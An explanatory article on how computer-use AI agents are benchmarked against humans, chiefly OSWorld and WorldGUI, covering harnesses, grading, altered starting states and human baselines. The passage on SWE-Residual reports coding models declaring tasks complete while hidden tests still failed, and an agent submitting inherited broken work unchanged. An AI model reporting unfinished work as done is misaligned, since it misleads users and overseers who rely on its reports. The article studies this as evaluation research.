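# Human and AI Success Rates on Computer-Use Benchmarks

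## How computer-use agents are tested

A computer-use agent is an AI system that carries out tasks by operating software as a person does. It receives pictures of the screen and sends back mouse movements, clicks and keystrokes. It uses ordinary programs, such as a spreadsheet or a browser, through their graphical user interface (GUI), the windows, menus and buttons made for human users. Programmers have long automated GUIs with scripts. *Large Language Model-Brained GUI Agents*, a 2024 survey of the field by Zhang, He and colleagues, points out that a script follows fixed steps and needs rewriting when a layout changes. An agent built on a large language model, the kind of AI behind chatbots, takes an instruction in everyday language and works out the steps itself.

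Researchers measure how well agents use computers with benchmarks, which are fixed sets of tasks, each with a way of deciding whether the agent succeeded. Many benchmarks also include a human success rate on the same tasks. Whether the gap between the human and agent rates shows how much agents still have to improve depends a good deal on how the test works.

*OSWorld* (Xie, Zhang and colleagues, 2024), one of the best-known benchmarks, contains 369 tasks on a real Ubuntu Linux desktop, taken from help forums, tutorials and users' questions. The tasks use a web browser, an office suite, an email client, a media player, a code editor, an image editor and the system's own tools, and 101 of them need more than one program. Scripts score the results. In July 2025 the maintainers repaired faulty tasks and renamed the benchmark OSWorld-Verified. Its website lets testers leave out eight tasks that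 depend on Google Drive, so some published scores cover 361 tasks.

*WorldGUI* (Zhao, Yang and colleagues, 2026) describes a benchmark of the same name that runs mainly on Windows. Its 611 tasks cover ten applications in five categories: office programs (PowerPoint, Word, Excel and Adobe Acrobat), Windows itself (Settings and File Explorer), the web (general browsing and YouTube), coding (Visual Studio Code) and media (the VLC player). Each task comes with a short instructional video, and most begin from a deliberately altered starting state. Tasks take six steps on average.

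### The loop and the parts of a test

An agent works in a loop. The harness, the software around the model, takes a screenshot and passes it to the model together with the instruction. The model writes its next action as a line of code, for example a click at the point 300 pixels from the left edge and 540 from the top. The harness carries out the action and takes a new screenshot, and the loop starts again. In *OSWorld 2.0* (2026), a successor benchmark of 108 much longer tasks, the harness waits three seconds after each action. The loop ends when the agent declares the task done or impossible, or runs out of steps.

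Each test begins with a fixed instruction and starting state. The instruction is a sentence or two, such as a request to delete the cookies that Amazon has stored. The starting state is everything already on the machine, including its files, the open programs and the page showing. OSWorld creates this state by resetting a virtual machine (a simulated computer running inside a real one) to a saved snapshot, then loading files and running set-up commands. WorldGUI doesn't use a virtual machine, but supplies a project file for each task so that every run opens the same document.

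Agents are mostly limited to actions a person could take with a mouse and keyboard, such as clicking, dragging, scrolling, typing and pressing shortcuts. Some harnesses allow more. *LongHorizon-Harness* (2026) also lets the agent run text commands on the same machine, so it can sometimes change a file without using the program's menus. This may be a good way to get work done, but it makes the comparison with a person using a mouse harder to interpret.

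The step budget is the maximum number of steps an agent may take on one task. Xie and colleagues allowed 15, which they judged enough for most OSWorld tasks. The main results in *OSWorld 2.0* use a budget of 500. Zhao and colleagues allow 4N+1 trials, where they set N from experience for each category of task.

The harness can change an agent's score. In *OSWorld 2.0*, Anthropic's model Claude Opus 4.7 completed 13.9% of tasks when it issued one action per step and 18.2% of the same tasks when it could send several at once. A published score therefore depends on the model, the harness and the budget. The "agent" being tested may be a general-purpose model, a model trained only for computer use, or a framework in which one model plans and another finds the buttons.

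### One task, from selection to verdict

One of the Excel tasks in WorldGUI is to merge the first eleven cells of the top row, A1 to K1. The reference plan is to select the cells, click Merge & Center, and click OK to confirm.

An agent starts with a screenshot of the open worksheet. It has to turn "select A1 to K1" into pixel positions, a skill known as grounding, then press the mouse button on A1 and drag to K1. The next screenshot should show eleven highlighted cells. If the highlight is on row 2 instead, the agent needs to catch the mistake at this point, because everything afterwards will look normal. The agent then clicks Merge & Center on the Home tab of the toolbar, switching to that tab first if another is open. When a confirmation box appears, the agent clicks OK, sees one wide cell where there were eleven, and declares the task finished.

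In WorldGUI, people look at the result and decide whether the agent succeeded. OSWorld uses scripts to check its spreadsheet tasks. After the agent stops, the harness retrieves the saved file, and a script opens it with a programming library and either compares it with a reference copy or looks up a particular property. For this task, such a script would look for a merged range from A1 to K1. Merging only A1 to J1 would fail under either method, with no partial credit for including ten of the eleven cells.

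### The formal description

Both Xie and colleagues and Zhao and colleagues describe this set-up as a partially observable Markov decision process, or POMDP, a standard mathematical model of acting on incomplete information. In the simpler version that Zhao and colleagues use, it has five parts, written (S, O, A, T, R):

- S is the set of states the machine can be in, including everything not on display.
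- O is the set of observations, meaning what the agent can receive, such as a screenshot.
- A is the set of actions.
- T is the transition rule, which gives the next state from the present state and the action.
- R is the reward, the signal that records success.

At step t, the machine is in state s_t. The agent receives an observation o_t and chooses an action a_t, which moves the machine to state s_{t+1} and produces a new observation. "Markov" means that the next state depends only on the current state and the action. Xie and colleagues add a set of goals because the same desktop can be used for many different instructions.

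Computer-use tasks are partially observable, meaning that a screenshot shows only part of the machine's state. A screenshot of a spreadsheet leaves out the rows below the window's edge, the other sheets, and the contents of the file on disk. Because different states can produce the same screenshot, an agent has to remember what it did earlier or spend steps scrolling or opening menus to check. In the 2024 OSWorld tests, the models received only their three most recent pairs of observation and action, so they had no access to anything older unless it was still on the screen.

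WorldGUI scores each task as pass or fail at the end, with no credit for elegance or near misses. Zhang and colleagues similarly define the task success rate by whether the agent reached the required final state, regardless of the steps it took. Scoring only the final state avoids a problem with some earlier tests, which compared each of an agent's actions with a recorded demonstration and so penalised it for using a keyboard shortcut where the demonstrator used a menu.

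Alternating between screenshots and actions works well for a spreadsheet, which doesn't change while the agent thinks, but less well for screens that do. In one *OSWorld 2.0* task, a promotional pop-up drifts across a hotel-booking site. The agent correctly locates the close button in its screenshot, but the button has moved by the time the agent clicks. People close the same pop-up easily. Only six of the 108 tasks have this feature, but the difficulty comes from the delay between screenshot and click and has little to do with understanding the page.

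### Three ways of judging success

A script that inspects files and settings is the most exact of the three methods. It can read data that screenshots don't show, such as stored cookies, configuration files and the true contents of a cell. OSWorld has 134 different checking functions, and writing the check for a single task took about two hours. But a script accepts only the outcomes its author anticipated. *Agentic Reward Modeling* (2026) describes an OSWorld-Verified task in which the agent added a column at position D. The script checked only column C and failed the run, but human reviewers judged it a success. In the same audit, every run that the scripts passed was a real success. Scripts can also pass runs that should fail, however. *OSWorld 2.0* gives the example of a task that asks for the shortest walking route, where a script that checks only the places along the way would accept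 a driving route.

Human judges are better at handling unexpected answers, and they can assess whether an email is polite or an edited photograph looks right. But they are slow and expensive, and they disagree with one another. For *Benchmarking LLM Judges for Mobile Agent Evaluation* (2026), nine graduate students labelled 931 runs of phone-operating agents as success or failure, with two to four students judging each run. Before they discussed the disputed cases, pairs of judges agreed 88.4% of the time on average, which is low for a yes-or-no question. The WorldGUI results also rely on human judgment, but Zhao and colleagues report no comparable figure.

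Anyone who judges a run from pictures can also miss a detail. *The Art of Building Verifiers for Computer Use Agents* (2026) describes a task to find the shop item whose image was a desktop screenshot. The agent ended up on an item whose image was a phone screenshot, and the run was recorded as a success.

The cheap alternative is to have a second AI model check the screenshots against a checklist. *OpenComputer* (2026) compared a script and a model judge, both using the same checklist, with human annotators on 120 finished runs. The script agreed with the human verdict on 113 runs and the model on 95. The gap was much smaller on individual checklist items, where the script agreed with the humans 97.3% of the time and the model 92.2%, but a single wrong item can reverse the verdict on a whole task. The model judge did worst when the evidence was off the screen, for example in a log that had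 scrolled out of view. The researchers tested the finished version of their own script, so a hastily written one might not have outperformed the model by as much.

Long runs make grading harder. For *OSWorld-Pro* (2026), researchers wanted a model to judge every step of runs lasting hundreds of steps. This meant sending the model up to hundreds of screenshots, about 500 megabytes of data, in one request. They got this to work only with OpenAI's GPT-5.6 models.

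*OSWorld 2.0* combines scripts with model judges, which seems sensible. Scripts do most of the scoring, while models contribute 11.53% of the total score through yes-or-no items that a script cannot judge. On a sample of these items from 20 tasks, the four candidate judges agreed with human annotators between 93.0% and 98.5% of the time, and *OSWorld 2.0* uses the one that agreed most often. These figures are for single items, so they are comparable to the 92.2% from *OpenComputer*, not to its 95 runs out of 120.

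With any testing method, recorded failures can have different causes. *How Benchmarks Mis-Score Computer-Use Agents* (2026) distinguishes real failures by the agent from correct results that the checker rejected and from tasks that were broken from the start.

### Success rate, partial score and gap

The success rate is the share of tasks whose goal was judged fully achieved:

success rate = tasks fully achieved ÷ all tasks in the test

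Thirty of OSWorld's 369 tasks are deliberately impossible. They ask for features that the software has dropped or never had, and the correct response is to declare failure. An agent that declared failure on every task, without doing anything else, would score 8.1%, which is higher than most of the configurations that Xie and colleagues tested in 2024. OSWorld's scripts can also award partial credit for a task, so its published success rates are not exactly the percentage of tasks completed.

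Pass-or-fail scoring loses a lot of information on long tasks, because an agent that did nearly everything but forgot the last check gets the same zero as one that did nothing. *OSWorld 2.0* therefore divides each task into weighted checkpoints, 27.25 on average, which the agent can satisfy in any order. The partial score is the weighted share of a task's checkpoints that the agent met, averaged over all tasks. An agent that met 26 of 27 equally weighted checkpoints on every task would have a partial score of 96% and a success rate of zero.

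Real results show a similar but smaller gap between partial score and success rate. The best agent in *OSWorld 2.0*, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had a partial score of 54.8% and a success rate of 20.6%. The two measures can also rank agents differently. OpenAI's GPT-5.5 had a slightly higher partial score than Claude Opus 4.7, 49.5% to 48.9%, but a lower success rate, 13.0% to 18.2%. Someone who wants an expense claim filed will care about the success rate. It is a mistake to treat a partial score as a success rate, or to compare one agent's partial score with another's success rate.

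The gap between humans and an agent is the human success rate minus the agent's, in percentage points. The human success rate, or human baseline, is measured on the same tasks with a stated group of people under stated conditions, and it is rarely 100%. On WorldGUI, the human baseline was 85.3% and the best agent, built on OpenAI's GPT-5.1, scored 45.8%, a gap of 39.5 points. On the original OSWorld in 2024, the human baseline was 72.36% and the best agent scored 12.24%, a gap of about 60 points.

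By June 2026, Claude Opus 4.8 had reached 83.5% on OSWorld-Verified, a repaired version of OSWorld. That was about 11 points above the human success rate from 2024, but the people had taken the original test, so the two scores come from slightly different sets of tasks.

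## How one task becomes several: meta and augmented tasks

WorldGUI's 611 tasks cover only 111 different goals. Each goal has one meta task, which begins from the software's ordinary starting state, and several augmented tasks, which begin from a deliberately altered one. For example, one meta task is to merge cells A1 to K1 in Excel, and an augmented version starts with cells A2 to K2 already highlighted. The request and the correct result are the same in both, but an agent that doesn't look closely will merge the wrong row in the augmented version.

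Zhao and colleagues built the benchmark this way because people often ask for help partway through a job, with the wrong menu open or half the work done. A benchmark that starts each task from only one clean state can't test whether an agent can handle those situations.

### The six construction steps

Four students created the tasks: one doctoral student, one master's student and two undergraduates, all of whom first had training on the software. They divided the programs between them, so that one person handled PowerPoint, Word and Excel, and another handled Acrobat and VLC. (They later tested one another's tasks to produce the human baseline.) The work went as follows:

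1. The annotators looked for tutorials on YouTube, watched them and downloaded a varied selection.
2. Scripts helped to cut the tutorials into clips of 30 seconds to 3 minutes, and a person checked the cuts.
3. The annotators wrote a user query for each clip. This is the request that the agent receives, such as to compress a video into a 1080p MPEG-4 file.
4. The team prepared each task's project file, such as a slide deck or a PDF. Web tasks have an address instead.
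5. An agent built on OpenAI's model GPT-4o drafted a reference plan from the query and the video. An annotator then watched the video, carried out the task with the draft in hand, and corrected any steps that were wrong or missing.
6. The annotators came up with altered starting states and created the pre-actions that produce them, using scripts and simple agents to help with the code.

A model therefore helped with the plans and the pre-actions, but people chose the goals, the wording and the alterations.

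The agents under test never see the reference plan, which Zhao and colleagues used only to construct pre-actions. They do get the video, which shows the usual steps from the usual starting point. It is therefore a good guide to a meta task, but it can be slightly misleading for an augmented task, where an agent that copies the tutorial exactly may go wrong from the first click.

### What a pre-action does

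A pre-action is a short piece of Python code that operates the mouse and keyboard before the agent gets its first screenshot. In an Adobe Acrobat example that Zhao and colleagues publish with their data, the meta task is to delete the phrase "College of Design and Engineering" from a PDF. The reference plan is to open the editing tool, select the phrase, press Delete, and close the tool. For one of the augmented tasks, the pre-action clicks on the document and scrolls a long way down, so the phrase is no longer on the screen. The agent has to go back and find it before deleting it.

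The annotators rated the meta task simple and this version hard. Most people would probably scroll up without thinking, but the agent's first screenshot doesn't show the phrase.

In the POMDP notation, the pre-action replaces the initial state s_0 with another state, s_0′. The available actions, the transition rule and the reward stay the same. So if an agent often succeeds from s_0 but rarely from s_0′, the change in starting state probably caused the difference, provided there are enough runs to rule out chance.

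### Add-step, trim-step and adjust-step

Zhao and colleagues sort the alterations into three types according to what they do to the correct plan.

An add-step alteration puts the software in a state unrelated to the task, so the agent needs extra steps to return to the task. A trim-step alteration completes one or more of the task's steps in advance, so the agent should skip them. An adjust-step alteration makes a small change to the existing state, such as opening another tab or an unrelated drop-down menu. It usually requires no new steps, but the agent may misread the screen and skip a step it still needs.

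The cell-merging task has a version of each:

| Starting state | Type | Correct plan | Steps |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary worksheet, Home tab open | Meta task | Select A1 to K1; click Merge & Center; click OK | 3 |
| Data tab open, which hides Merge & Center | Add-step | Select A1 to K1; open the Home tab; click Merge & Center; click OK | 4 |
| A1 to K1 already highlighted | Trim-step | Click Merge & Center; click OK | 2 |
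| A2 to K2 already highlighted | Adjust-step | Select A1 to K1; click Merge & Center; click OK | 3 |

All four should end with the same merged cell.

An agent that rigidly followed the ordinary three-step plan without looking at the screen would fail the add-step task, because with the Data tab open the Merge & Center button isn't there to click. It would succeed with A1 to K1 already highlighted, since selecting the same cells again only wastes an action. It would also succeed at the adjust-step task, where A2 to K2 is highlighted, because the new selection replaces the wrong one. An agent would fail that task if it looked carelessly, saw a highlighted row of about the right width, and skipped the selection.

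The difficulty of a trim-step task depends on whether the agent can safely repeat the step that has already been completed. For example, if a task involves opening a drop-down menu, the pre-action may open it. An agent that clicks the menu again will close it, and the rest of its plan will then fail.

The PowerPoint tasks work similarly. One is to set the words "US SUBMARINE DAY" on the first slide to font size 40. The ordinary plan is to select the words and then change the size on the Home tab. An add-step version begins with the Animation tab open. The agent still selects the words first, but then it needs to notice that the font controls are missing and return to the Home tab. An agent that checked the screen only at the start could miss this.

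Another PowerPoint task is to add a note to the second slide. In one version the pre-action clicks on slide 3, and the agent has to detect that it's on the wrong slide. In another the pre-action opens the Replace window, which the agent has to close first.

The boundaries between the types are fuzzy. Zhao and colleagues list opening another tab as a typical adjust-step alteration, yet in the Excel and PowerPoint examples an open tab forces the agent to add a step. Annotators presumably had to decide case by case. Comparisons of success rates between the three types should allow for some tasks that could as easily have been assigned to another type.

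### How many tasks there are

The benchmark has 111 meta tasks and 500 augmented tasks. Zhao and colleagues write that they augmented each meta task five times, which would give 555 augmented tasks, but the average is about 4.5. Their counts by type are 255 add-step, 130 adjust-step and 119 trim-step tasks, which add up to 504 rather than 500. Neither discrepancy matters much. About half of the augmented tasks are add-step. In File Explorer, the annotators couldn't think of many adjust-step alterations because the program's interface is so simple.

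| Application | Tasks | Average length in steps |
|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 64 | 7.1 |
| Word | 63 | 4.1 |
| Excel | 70 | 5.1 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 66 | 5.1 |
| Visual Studio Code | 56 | 4.4 |
| Windows Settings | 69 | 7.1 |
| File Explorer | 44 | 5.1 |
| Web browser | 59 | 7.8 |
| YouTube | 61 | 4.8 |
| VLC player | 59 | 10.8 |

VLC tasks are by far the longest, at more than twice the length of a typical Word task. These lengths may describe the meta tasks better than the augmented ones. In the published Acrobat example, the meta task has a length of four steps, but the augmented task's length and reference plan are blank.

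Augmented tasks make up 82% of WorldGUI's tasks, so an agent's overall success rate is mostly its success rate from altered starts. Office programs account for 263 of the tasks, or 43%, so performance on them also has a large effect on the overall rate.

Tasks that share a goal are also not independent tests. If an agent can't find the menu for converting a video in VLC, it will probably fail every version of that task. VLC appears to have 10 meta tasks and 49 augmented ones, since all scores on the meta tasks are multiples of 10% and those on the augmented tasks are multiples of about 2%. These 59 tasks therefore provide less information about an agent than 59 unrelated tasks would, and a small difference between two agents on VLC means very little.

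In February 2025, Zhao and colleagues released a smaller version of WorldGUI with 315 tasks, made up of 107 meta tasks and 208 augmented ones, with up to three alterations for each goal. Its media tasks used Stable Diffusion, an image generator, while the current version uses VLC. The benchmark has since grown almost entirely through augmented tasks, which have gone from 66% of the total to 82%. Agents tend to do worse on these tasks, so the same agent would probably get a lower overall score on the larger version, and scores from the two versions aren't interchangeable.

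### Other things a test can vary

WorldGUI changes how far along the task is when the agent takes over, but keeps the software's normal button layout and the wording of the instruction. Other tests change the interface, the user's data or the instruction, or rerun the task unchanged.

For *GUI-Robust* (2025), Yang, Song and colleagues recorded volunteers using familiar websites and desktop programs, and turned the recordings into 5,318 tasks. Two hundred of these contain something abnormal: a click that has no effect, an unexpected login page, a captcha, an advertisement, a cookie notice, a page that is slow to load, or a lost connection. Sometimes the right response is to wait or to ask a person to step in, and the test includes an action for each.

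The best agent that Yang and colleagues tested, UI-TARS-1.5, completed 21.61% of a sample of ordinary tasks and 4.73% of the abnormal ones. The two figures come from different tasks, so the anomalies may not explain the whole drop. WorldGUI allows a closer comparison because its meta and augmented tasks share their goals. *GUI-Robust* is also static. The agent sees recorded screenshots and passes only if every action and click position matches the one recorded path.

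The source of the obstacles distinguishes WorldGUI from *GUI-Robust* better than their type does. WorldGUI's Replace window is there because someone clicked Replace, as a user might have done, whereas the website or the network produces most of the obstacles in *GUI-Robust*, whatever the user was doing. Zhao and colleagues describe *GUI-Robust* as a test of layout shifts, visual noise and pop-ups, and they consider this kind of robustness largely separate from the kind that WorldGUI measures. This isn't quite right, because layout shifts are not among *GUI-Robust*'s seven anomalies, and pop-ups occur in both benchmarks. Several of WorldGUI's examples begin with a pop-up already open.

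Later tests put such interruptions into running software, where the agent can respond to them. In *D-GARA*, Chen, Zhao and colleagues (2025) added permission requests, battery warnings and update prompts to live Android tasks and found that agents did substantially worse. *RealGUINoise* (2026) covers everyday disturbances on more than one platform.

Even without interruptions, screens differ from one person's device to another's. *Can Agents Work for Everyone?* (2026) describes a test of six phone agents on interfaces filled with different users' data. The agents' average success rate ranged from 43.8% to 53.1%, depending on the user profile. WorldGUI uses fixed project files, so it doesn't include this variation.

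Rewording the instruction seems to matter less, at least when the original was clear. *GUI vs. CLI* (2026) replaced ordinary instructions with step-by-step ones and kept the rest of the test fixed. The share of tasks fully completed went from 59.7% to 60.2%, although the agents finished about a fifth faster. *How GUI Agents Fail* (2026) made a similar comparison over 1,859 matched pairs of runs, in which agents succeeded 639 times with detailed instructions and 655 times with concise ones. Wording matters more when instructions are ambiguous. *On the Reliability of Computer Use Agents* (Gonzalez-Pumariega, Agashe and colleagues, 2026) found that the way a task is specified affects how reliably agents complete it.

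The same researchers ran unchanged OSWorld tasks repeatedly and saw agents fail tasks they had completed before. So when an agent passes a WorldGUI meta task and fails one of its variants, a single run of each isn't enough to tell whether the alteration caused the failure or the agent was unlucky. An average over hundreds of tasks is much more reliable evidence than any individual pair.

### Do the alterations resemble real requests for help?

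Most of these starting states seem plausible individually. People do leave the wrong tab open, scroll away from the part they want to change, and forget to close windows. But the annotators made these situations up, whereas Yang and colleagues took their anomalies from recorded use. So WorldGUI can show that agents have trouble with such states, but not how often agents would encounter them in real use.

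The requests are also less natural than the states. Someone who has already selected the cells and got stuck would probably ask where the merge button is. In WorldGUI the wording of the request stays the same, so the user still asks for the whole job. This keeps the comparison controlled, but it removes a clue that an agent would often have in real use.

A bigger omission is work that has already been done incorrectly. Trim-step alterations complete steps correctly, so the agent only needs to notice that they are done. But people who ask for help have often made a mistake, and they may not know it.

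Research on coding agents, which write and edit software mainly through text commands, suggests that this could make a large difference. For *SWE-Residual*, Li, Liu and colleagues (2026) had three AI models attempt programming tasks and kept the cases where the model declared the work complete but hidden tests still failed. They then gave a different agent the original request, with the leftover state as its starting point, and didn't mention the earlier attempt. The benchmark has 198 of these states.

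On tasks from DeepSWE, a set of code-repository problems, the five agents tested had success rates 20.6 to 53.5 percentage points lower when they inherited changes than when they started the same tasks clean. The agents tended to accept the inherited changes. In most of the failed DeepSWE runs, the same hidden tests failed at the end as at the beginning. One agent looked over the changes, ran the available tests and submitted the work without editing any files, though it could pass all 11 of the failing tests from a clean start.

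These figures don't carry over directly to spreadsheets and slides. Li and colleagues also kept only work that was wrong even though its author had declared it complete, so a typical handover would be easier. Still, their method has a clear advantage over writing alterations by hand, because somebody or something really made the mistakes. The nearest equivalent in WorldGUI is the Excel task with A2 to K2 highlighted, which looks like a finished first step but isn't. An agent can see this one-row mistake on the screen and correct it with one drag of the mouse.

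### Are all the variants solvable?

An alteration could accidentally make a task impossible, and agents would then be penalized unfairly for failing it. Zhao and colleagues checked each pre-action by hand to make sure the task remained solvable. The human results provide a rough second check, because a task that a person completed must be possible. People completed 85.3% of WorldGUI's tasks, or about 520. The remaining 90 or so may be hard, unclear or broken, and the success rate alone doesn't distinguish between these.

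A variant that worked when the annotators built it may also stop working. Some pre-actions click at fixed screen positions, such as the Acrobat one, which clicks 540 pixels across and 800 down. On a different screen, or with the window in a different place, the click could land on something else and produce the wrong starting state. The 120 browser and YouTube tasks also depend on websites whose owners can redesign them.

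Changes left over from earlier runs are another risk. Zhao and colleagues note that most software saves the user's last configuration, so a fresh project file restores the document but not the program's settings. If an agent switches on a Windows setting in one run, it may still be on when the next variant begins, leaving the task partly or wholly done. Testers have to remember to undo such changes between runs. OSWorld's snapshots undo them automatically.

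### Do hand-written alterations favour certain failures?

They probably do. The annotators wrote many of the alterations with a particular mistake in mind. The PowerPoint version that begins on slide 3, for instance, has a note that the agent may forget to click on slide 2. An agent can do well on WorldGUI by avoiding the mistakes that four students thought of. These are mostly navigation problems, such as the wrong tab, the wrong slide, or a menu or window in the way. Far fewer involve faulty content, such as a half-edited formula.

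The division of labour adds to this. Because one annotator handled PowerPoint, Word and Excel, a difference between Excel and VLC could partly reflect two annotators' different ideas of a good alteration. Zhao and colleagues gave all four annotators a standard protocol to limit such differences. This should help, but it can't make the annotators equally inventive.

The benchmark may also favor WorldGUI-Agent, a framework that Zhao and colleagues introduce in the same paper and that can run on various models. Before each step of its plan, the agent checks the screen and decides whether to carry out the step, skip it, change it, add another, or treat it as already finished. These decisions closely match the benchmark's alterations. For example, the agent can add a step in an add-step task and skip one in a trim-step task, which is what those tasks require. The design is reasonable and probably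 useful outside the benchmark too. But the same people decided what would go wrong and built an agent to deal with it, which gives WorldGUI-Agent a head start over agents designed with other problems in mind.

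## Who the human experts are and why they watch one video

WorldGUI's human success rate of 85.3% comes from four students, who an appendix shows also created the tasks. WorldGUI calls them "expert participants" when reporting the main results, and elsewhere mentions their strong coding and software backgrounds. "Expert" here means good with computers in general, not experienced in a profession related to each application, such as video editing for VLC or accounting for Excel.

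Zhao and colleagues had each student test software that someone else had handled, because anyone who had written a task would have an advantage on it. The students watched the instructional video once and then tried the task.

### One tester for each application

| Student | Created tasks for | Tested | Tasks tested |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | PowerPoint, Word, Excel | Visual Studio Code, VLC player, web browser | 174 |
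| B | Adobe Acrobat, VLC player | Excel, Windows Settings | 139 |
| C | Windows Settings, "Web" | PowerPoint, File Explorer, YouTube | 169 |
| D | Visual Studio Code, File Explorer | Word, Adobe Acrobat | 129 |

Every application appears exactly once under "Tested", so each task had only one tester, although Zhao and colleagues describe the human result as an average over four participants. The published rate for each category corresponds to a whole number of successful tasks, and these add up to 521 successes in 611 tasks, or 85.3%.

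This makes each application's human result depend on one person. If student C happens to be quick with PowerPoint, PowerPoint will look easy for people in general, and the data can't separate the student's skill from the application's difficulty. A second tester on even a sample of the tasks would have helped. *Office Comprehension Benchmark* (2026), which tests questions about Word, PowerPoint and Excel files, has the same weakness and lists it as a limitation, because one person per question was too few to measure how much people differ.

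The YouTube tasks may be an exception to the rule that nobody tests their own software. YouTube appears in the list of who tested what but not in the list of who created what. Zhao and colleagues group YouTube and general browsing together as web usage, so student C's entry "Web" may cover both. In that case, C tested 61 tasks that C had written, a tenth of the benchmark. Alternatively, another student wrote them and the table is missing that entry. This matters little for the overall figure, because even if C completed all 61, the human success rate on the other 550 tasks would still be 83.6%.

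### What the testers already knew

The four students knew the software, though they hadn't written the tasks they tested. All of them trained on WorldGUI's applications before the work began, and as university students who build software benchmarks, they had presumably used Word, PowerPoint and a browser for years.

The students also knew how the test worked, because each had spent a good deal of time thinking up altered starting states for other programs. A student who opened an Excel task and found the wrong row highlighted knew that someone had probably done it on purpose. An outsider might take longer to notice, and an agent has no such warning unless its designers build one in. The students had this advantage on every augmented task.

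Repetition could matter even more, because the same student tested every version of a given goal. Student A's 174 tasks cover only 31 or 32 different goals. Someone who has just found VLC's conversion menu for the meta task will find it again easily when the next version starts with a stray window open. An agent normally starts each version with no memory of the others. Zhao and colleagues don't say what order the students took the tasks in, or whether "once" means one viewing per task or one per goal. If the students worked through the versions of a goal one after another, they had one viewing plus several rounds of practice by the end.

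### The case for one viewing

Zhao and colleagues justify the single viewing in one short phrase: people watch the video once, "similar to the model". The full argument presumably goes something like this:

1. A comparison between a person and an agent is fair only if both get the same help.
2. The agent gets the content of the video once, before it starts work.
3. The test should measure how well someone carries out a task, whether or not they had already mastered the program.
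4. One viewing fills in what a person doesn't know about the program, without turning the test into a practised routine.
5. So people should watch the video once.

Letting the experts watch the video once is a sensible compromise. Without any video, a person might fail a VLC task only because they had never heard of the conversion menu. With unlimited replays, they could pause after each click and copy it, though copying wouldn't be enough for the augmented tasks.

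But the agent gets less help than a person does, because it never sees the video. A speech-recognition model called Whisper turns the soundtrack into subtitles, and the agent writes its plan from this text, the request and a first screenshot. A person also sees the pointer move, the menus open and the finished result. The subtitles contain most of the useful information when the narrator names a command, as in "click Merge & Center", but almost none when the narrator says "click here and drag this across".

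The agent has some advantages too. It can consult every word of the subtitles while it plans, and it can refer to its written plan throughout the run, whereas a person has to remember a clip of up to three minutes. Zhao and colleagues' agent, WorldGUI-Agent, also receives a list of the buttons, icons and text on the screen with their positions, which other software extracts, while people have to find these by looking. It's hard to say which side has the overall advantage, and this probably varies between tutorials.

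The idea of setting aside prior mastery has a similar problem, because neither side starts fresh. The students had years of experience with a mouse, and the models were trained on data that contained a lot about Excel and Windows. Zhao and colleagues suggest that this prior knowledge is why agents do relatively well on Windows settings and file management. One video gives both sides some introduction to the task, but it can't cancel out these differences.

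I think the protocol aims to measure how well a skilled user performs a task just after being shown how, and the students' inside knowledge of the test raises their results somewhat above that level.

### Taking the video away

Zhao and colleagues tested how much the video helps the agent by having it plan from the user's request without the subtitles. In their results for five programs, overall success fell from 42.9% to 28.6%.

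The percentages match those of WorldGUI-Agent with GPT-4o on the meta tasks, which makes it possible to work out the probable number of tasks behind them:

| Program | Meta tasks | Successes with subtitles | Successes without |
|---|---|---|---|
| PowerPoint | 11 | 5 | 5 |
| Word | 11 | 4 | 3 |
| Excel | 12 | 6 | 3 |
| Adobe Acrobat | 11 | 4 | 2 |
| Visual Studio Code | 11 | 5 | 3 |
| All five | 56 | 24 | 16 |

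Success halved in Excel and didn't change in PowerPoint. Zhao and colleagues attribute the Excel result to the difficulty of the tasks and the special knowledge they need. That is plausible, but three tasks are little evidence for it. The explanation also fits poorly with their other example of work that needs a tutorial, designing visual effects on slides, because the subtitles made no difference in PowerPoint.

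The overall drop of eight tasks is better evidence, though still not conclusive. If the agent lost eight tasks and gained none, a result that one-sided would happen by luck less than 1% of the time. But agents' results vary from run to run, so the agent may have lost 12 tasks and gained four. A split at least that uneven would happen by luck about 8% of the time. The published totals are consistent with either case.

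The published comparison also leaves out Settings and File Explorer, where the video should matter least. Zhao and colleagues write that agents do relatively well on tasks in these programs because of their prior knowledge. The comparison uses GPT-4o, a model from 2024. A newer model probably knows more about Excel, so its performance might drop less without the subtitles.

Nobody repeated the experiment with the students by testing them without the video, so we don't know how much of their 85.3% depends on it. If they already knew most of the programs well, the video may have helped them less than it helped the agent, and the gap between them would be wider without it. If they relied on it heavily for VLC and Acrobat, the gap might be narrower. Giving an agent the pictures from the video as well as the words would also be useful, because it would make the help much more equal.

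Zhao and colleagues point out that other researchers can use WorldGUI without the videos. That's reasonable, but the human figure of 85.3% is then the wrong comparison, because it comes from people who had been shown what to do. Anyone reading a WorldGUI score therefore needs to check whether the agent had the subtitles.

### How other benchmarks chose their people

Xie and colleagues, by contrast, tested OSWorld on college computer science students who had basic software skills but had not seen the tasks or the software before. The students had no tutorial and completed 267 of the 369 tasks (72.36%).

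The claim that they were new to the software is believable for the GIMP image editor or the Thunderbird email client, but it's doubtful for Visual Studio Code, which many programmers use, and can hardly be true of the Chrome browser. Still, they had much less preparation than the people in WorldGUI. They may have been at a particular disadvantage on the 30 impossible tasks, because someone new to a program has little basis for deciding that a feature doesn't exist.

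The students took a median of about 112 seconds per task, and quite a few tasks took them 15 minutes or more. The agents in the same study were limited to 15 steps. A person can take far more than 15 steps in 15 minutes, so the students had more room to explore and recover from mistakes. Xie and colleagues also gave people 100 tasks from WebArena, an earlier benchmark of web tasks, under the same conditions. The people completed 88%, with a median time of about 35 seconds. So the human success rate on OSWorld reflects how hard its tasks are as well as how little the people knew.

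WorldGUI's human experts, who had a success rate of 85.3%, were given training, a video and several versions of each goal. OSWorld's students, who had a success rate of 72.36%, would probably have done a good deal better under the same conditions, so the gap doesn't show that WorldGUI is the easier benchmark.

*PPT-EVAL* (Gandhi, Suryanarayanan and colleagues, 2026) is closer to ordinary office work. Its 120 tasks, such as sorting a table or adding a shape to a diagram, use the web version of PowerPoint. Six annotators built the benchmark, and five other people attempted the tasks. The five were a graduate student and professionals in software testing, software engineering, marketing and data science, and their PowerPoint skills varied. They completed 80% of the tasks, compared with 45% for the best screen-operating agent, which was built on Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.5.

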